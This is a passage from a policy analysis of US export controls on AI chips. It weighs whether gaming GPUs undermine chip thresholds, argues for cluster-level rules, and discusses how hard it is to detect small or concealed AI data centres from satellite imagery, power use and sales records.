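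The same paper also contains evidence against restricting gaming cards. To find out which GPUs Tencent had used, Gupta and colleagues studied its code and found settings for direct data transfer between servers, which Nvidia supports only on data-centre GPUs. Tencent chose data-centre hardware even though it could legally buy any number of RTX 4090Ds at the time.

In response to the argument about software, Aarne and Petrie argue that the same improvements that let a company do more with weak chips also let its rivals do more with strong ones, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead. This is a good reply if the aim is to keep a lead, but it is less helpful if the aim is to stop someone from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. They suggest that countries with more computing power could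 use it to develop defences in the meantime.

They also say the October 2023 rule seems to have covered the relevant chips, since smuggling replaced legal workarounds. The H20 is a large exception.

Other replies accept that some chips get past the controls and argue that the added cost and delay are enough. In October 2023, market sources told CNAS (2023) that new orders in China for chips just under the thresholds would take more than half a year to arrive. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on chip shipments were. It argues that Chinese firms would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips, and that the remedy for outdated thresholds is to update them faster.

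CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei and finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns against measuring "what is easily quantifiable, not what matters" and prefers to judge the policy by total computing power. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. These gaps have several causes, including restrictions on chipmaking equipment and much larger American spending, so they don't show how much the performance thresholds contributed.

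The argument from cost and delay hardly applies to gaming cards, whatever its strength for data-centre chips. In 2026 a server with eight B300s cost roughly two to three times as much in China as in the United States, while the RTX 5090 cost no more in Shenzhen than in America. A control that neither raises a card's price nor keeps it off open sale isn't imposing much cost or delay on anyone. The cut-down variants do impose a small handicap, since an AI company that settles for a V2 gets a quarter less memory bandwidth than with an RTX 5090.

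Gupta and colleagues would rather have the government define the uses of AI that threaten public safety and build regularly updated tests for them. Government researchers would then train models on restricted hardware to see how close a Chinese developer could come. Officials would learn what a given set of chips makes possible, which they can't learn from any threshold. They would still have to decide which chips can be sold.

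### Controls on whole clusters

Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by getting more of them. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same total throughput and memory bandwidth. An article in Fortune (2025) argues that China can build powerful systems from weaker chips because it is good at packaging and connecting them, and that its fast-growing electricity supply makes their lower efficiency less of a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that export controls assume the government can stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so.

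The alternative is to regulate the whole system, as US rules already do in places. An older control-list entry for computers adds up performance across many chips. The rule on supplying Chinese supercomputers applies to systems that reach 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within a set volume. Gaming cards are good at 32-bit arithmetic because games use it, and about 1,900 RTX 5090s or 2,400 RTX 4090s would reach that level. The 12,000 RTX 4090s in the Urumqi tender would provide about five times that performance.

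An exporter who knows that a buyer is building such a cluster may therefore need a licence even for cards that 3A090 exempts, such as the V2. But this is hard to know, because a buyer can order through several distributors or divide the cards among smaller systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also unsure whether its definition of a supercomputer was too broad, and in 2023 it asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly meet it.

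The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad also uses a total, but it counts only chips covered by 3A090 and related entries, so a data centre full of V2s would add nothing. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Ansari describes, required reports on clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, regardless of the type of chip. Reaching that throughput at 16 bits would take about 240,000 RTX 5090s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

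Any cluster rule depends on someone finding the clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small an AI data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. The paper does not cover gaming cards, but the physical signs of a gaming-card cluster are much the same. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One automated satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

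The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't help much either, because a steady load of 100 kilowatts is common among medium-sized businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape notice if the owner were trying to hide the site.

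For gaming cards, these figures leave a wide gap between the clusters the law covers and those satellites can find. The 1,900 RTX 5090s that count as a supercomputer draw about 1.1 megawatts, excluding the rest of the servers. The 11,000 cards that might train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in two months draw about 6.5 megawatts. A less efficient cluster of 34,000 cards would draw almost 20 megawatts and be much easier to spot. DeepSeek's own 2,048 H800s would have needed about 2 megawatts.

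Sales records are also less useful for gaming cards. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Nobody could do that for cards that pass through distributors and shops to millions of individual buyers.

Monitoring from inside would give better information. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. But those operators were cooperating, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept such monitoring as a condition of buying American chips, but the owner of a warehouse full of gaming cards in China has no reason to.
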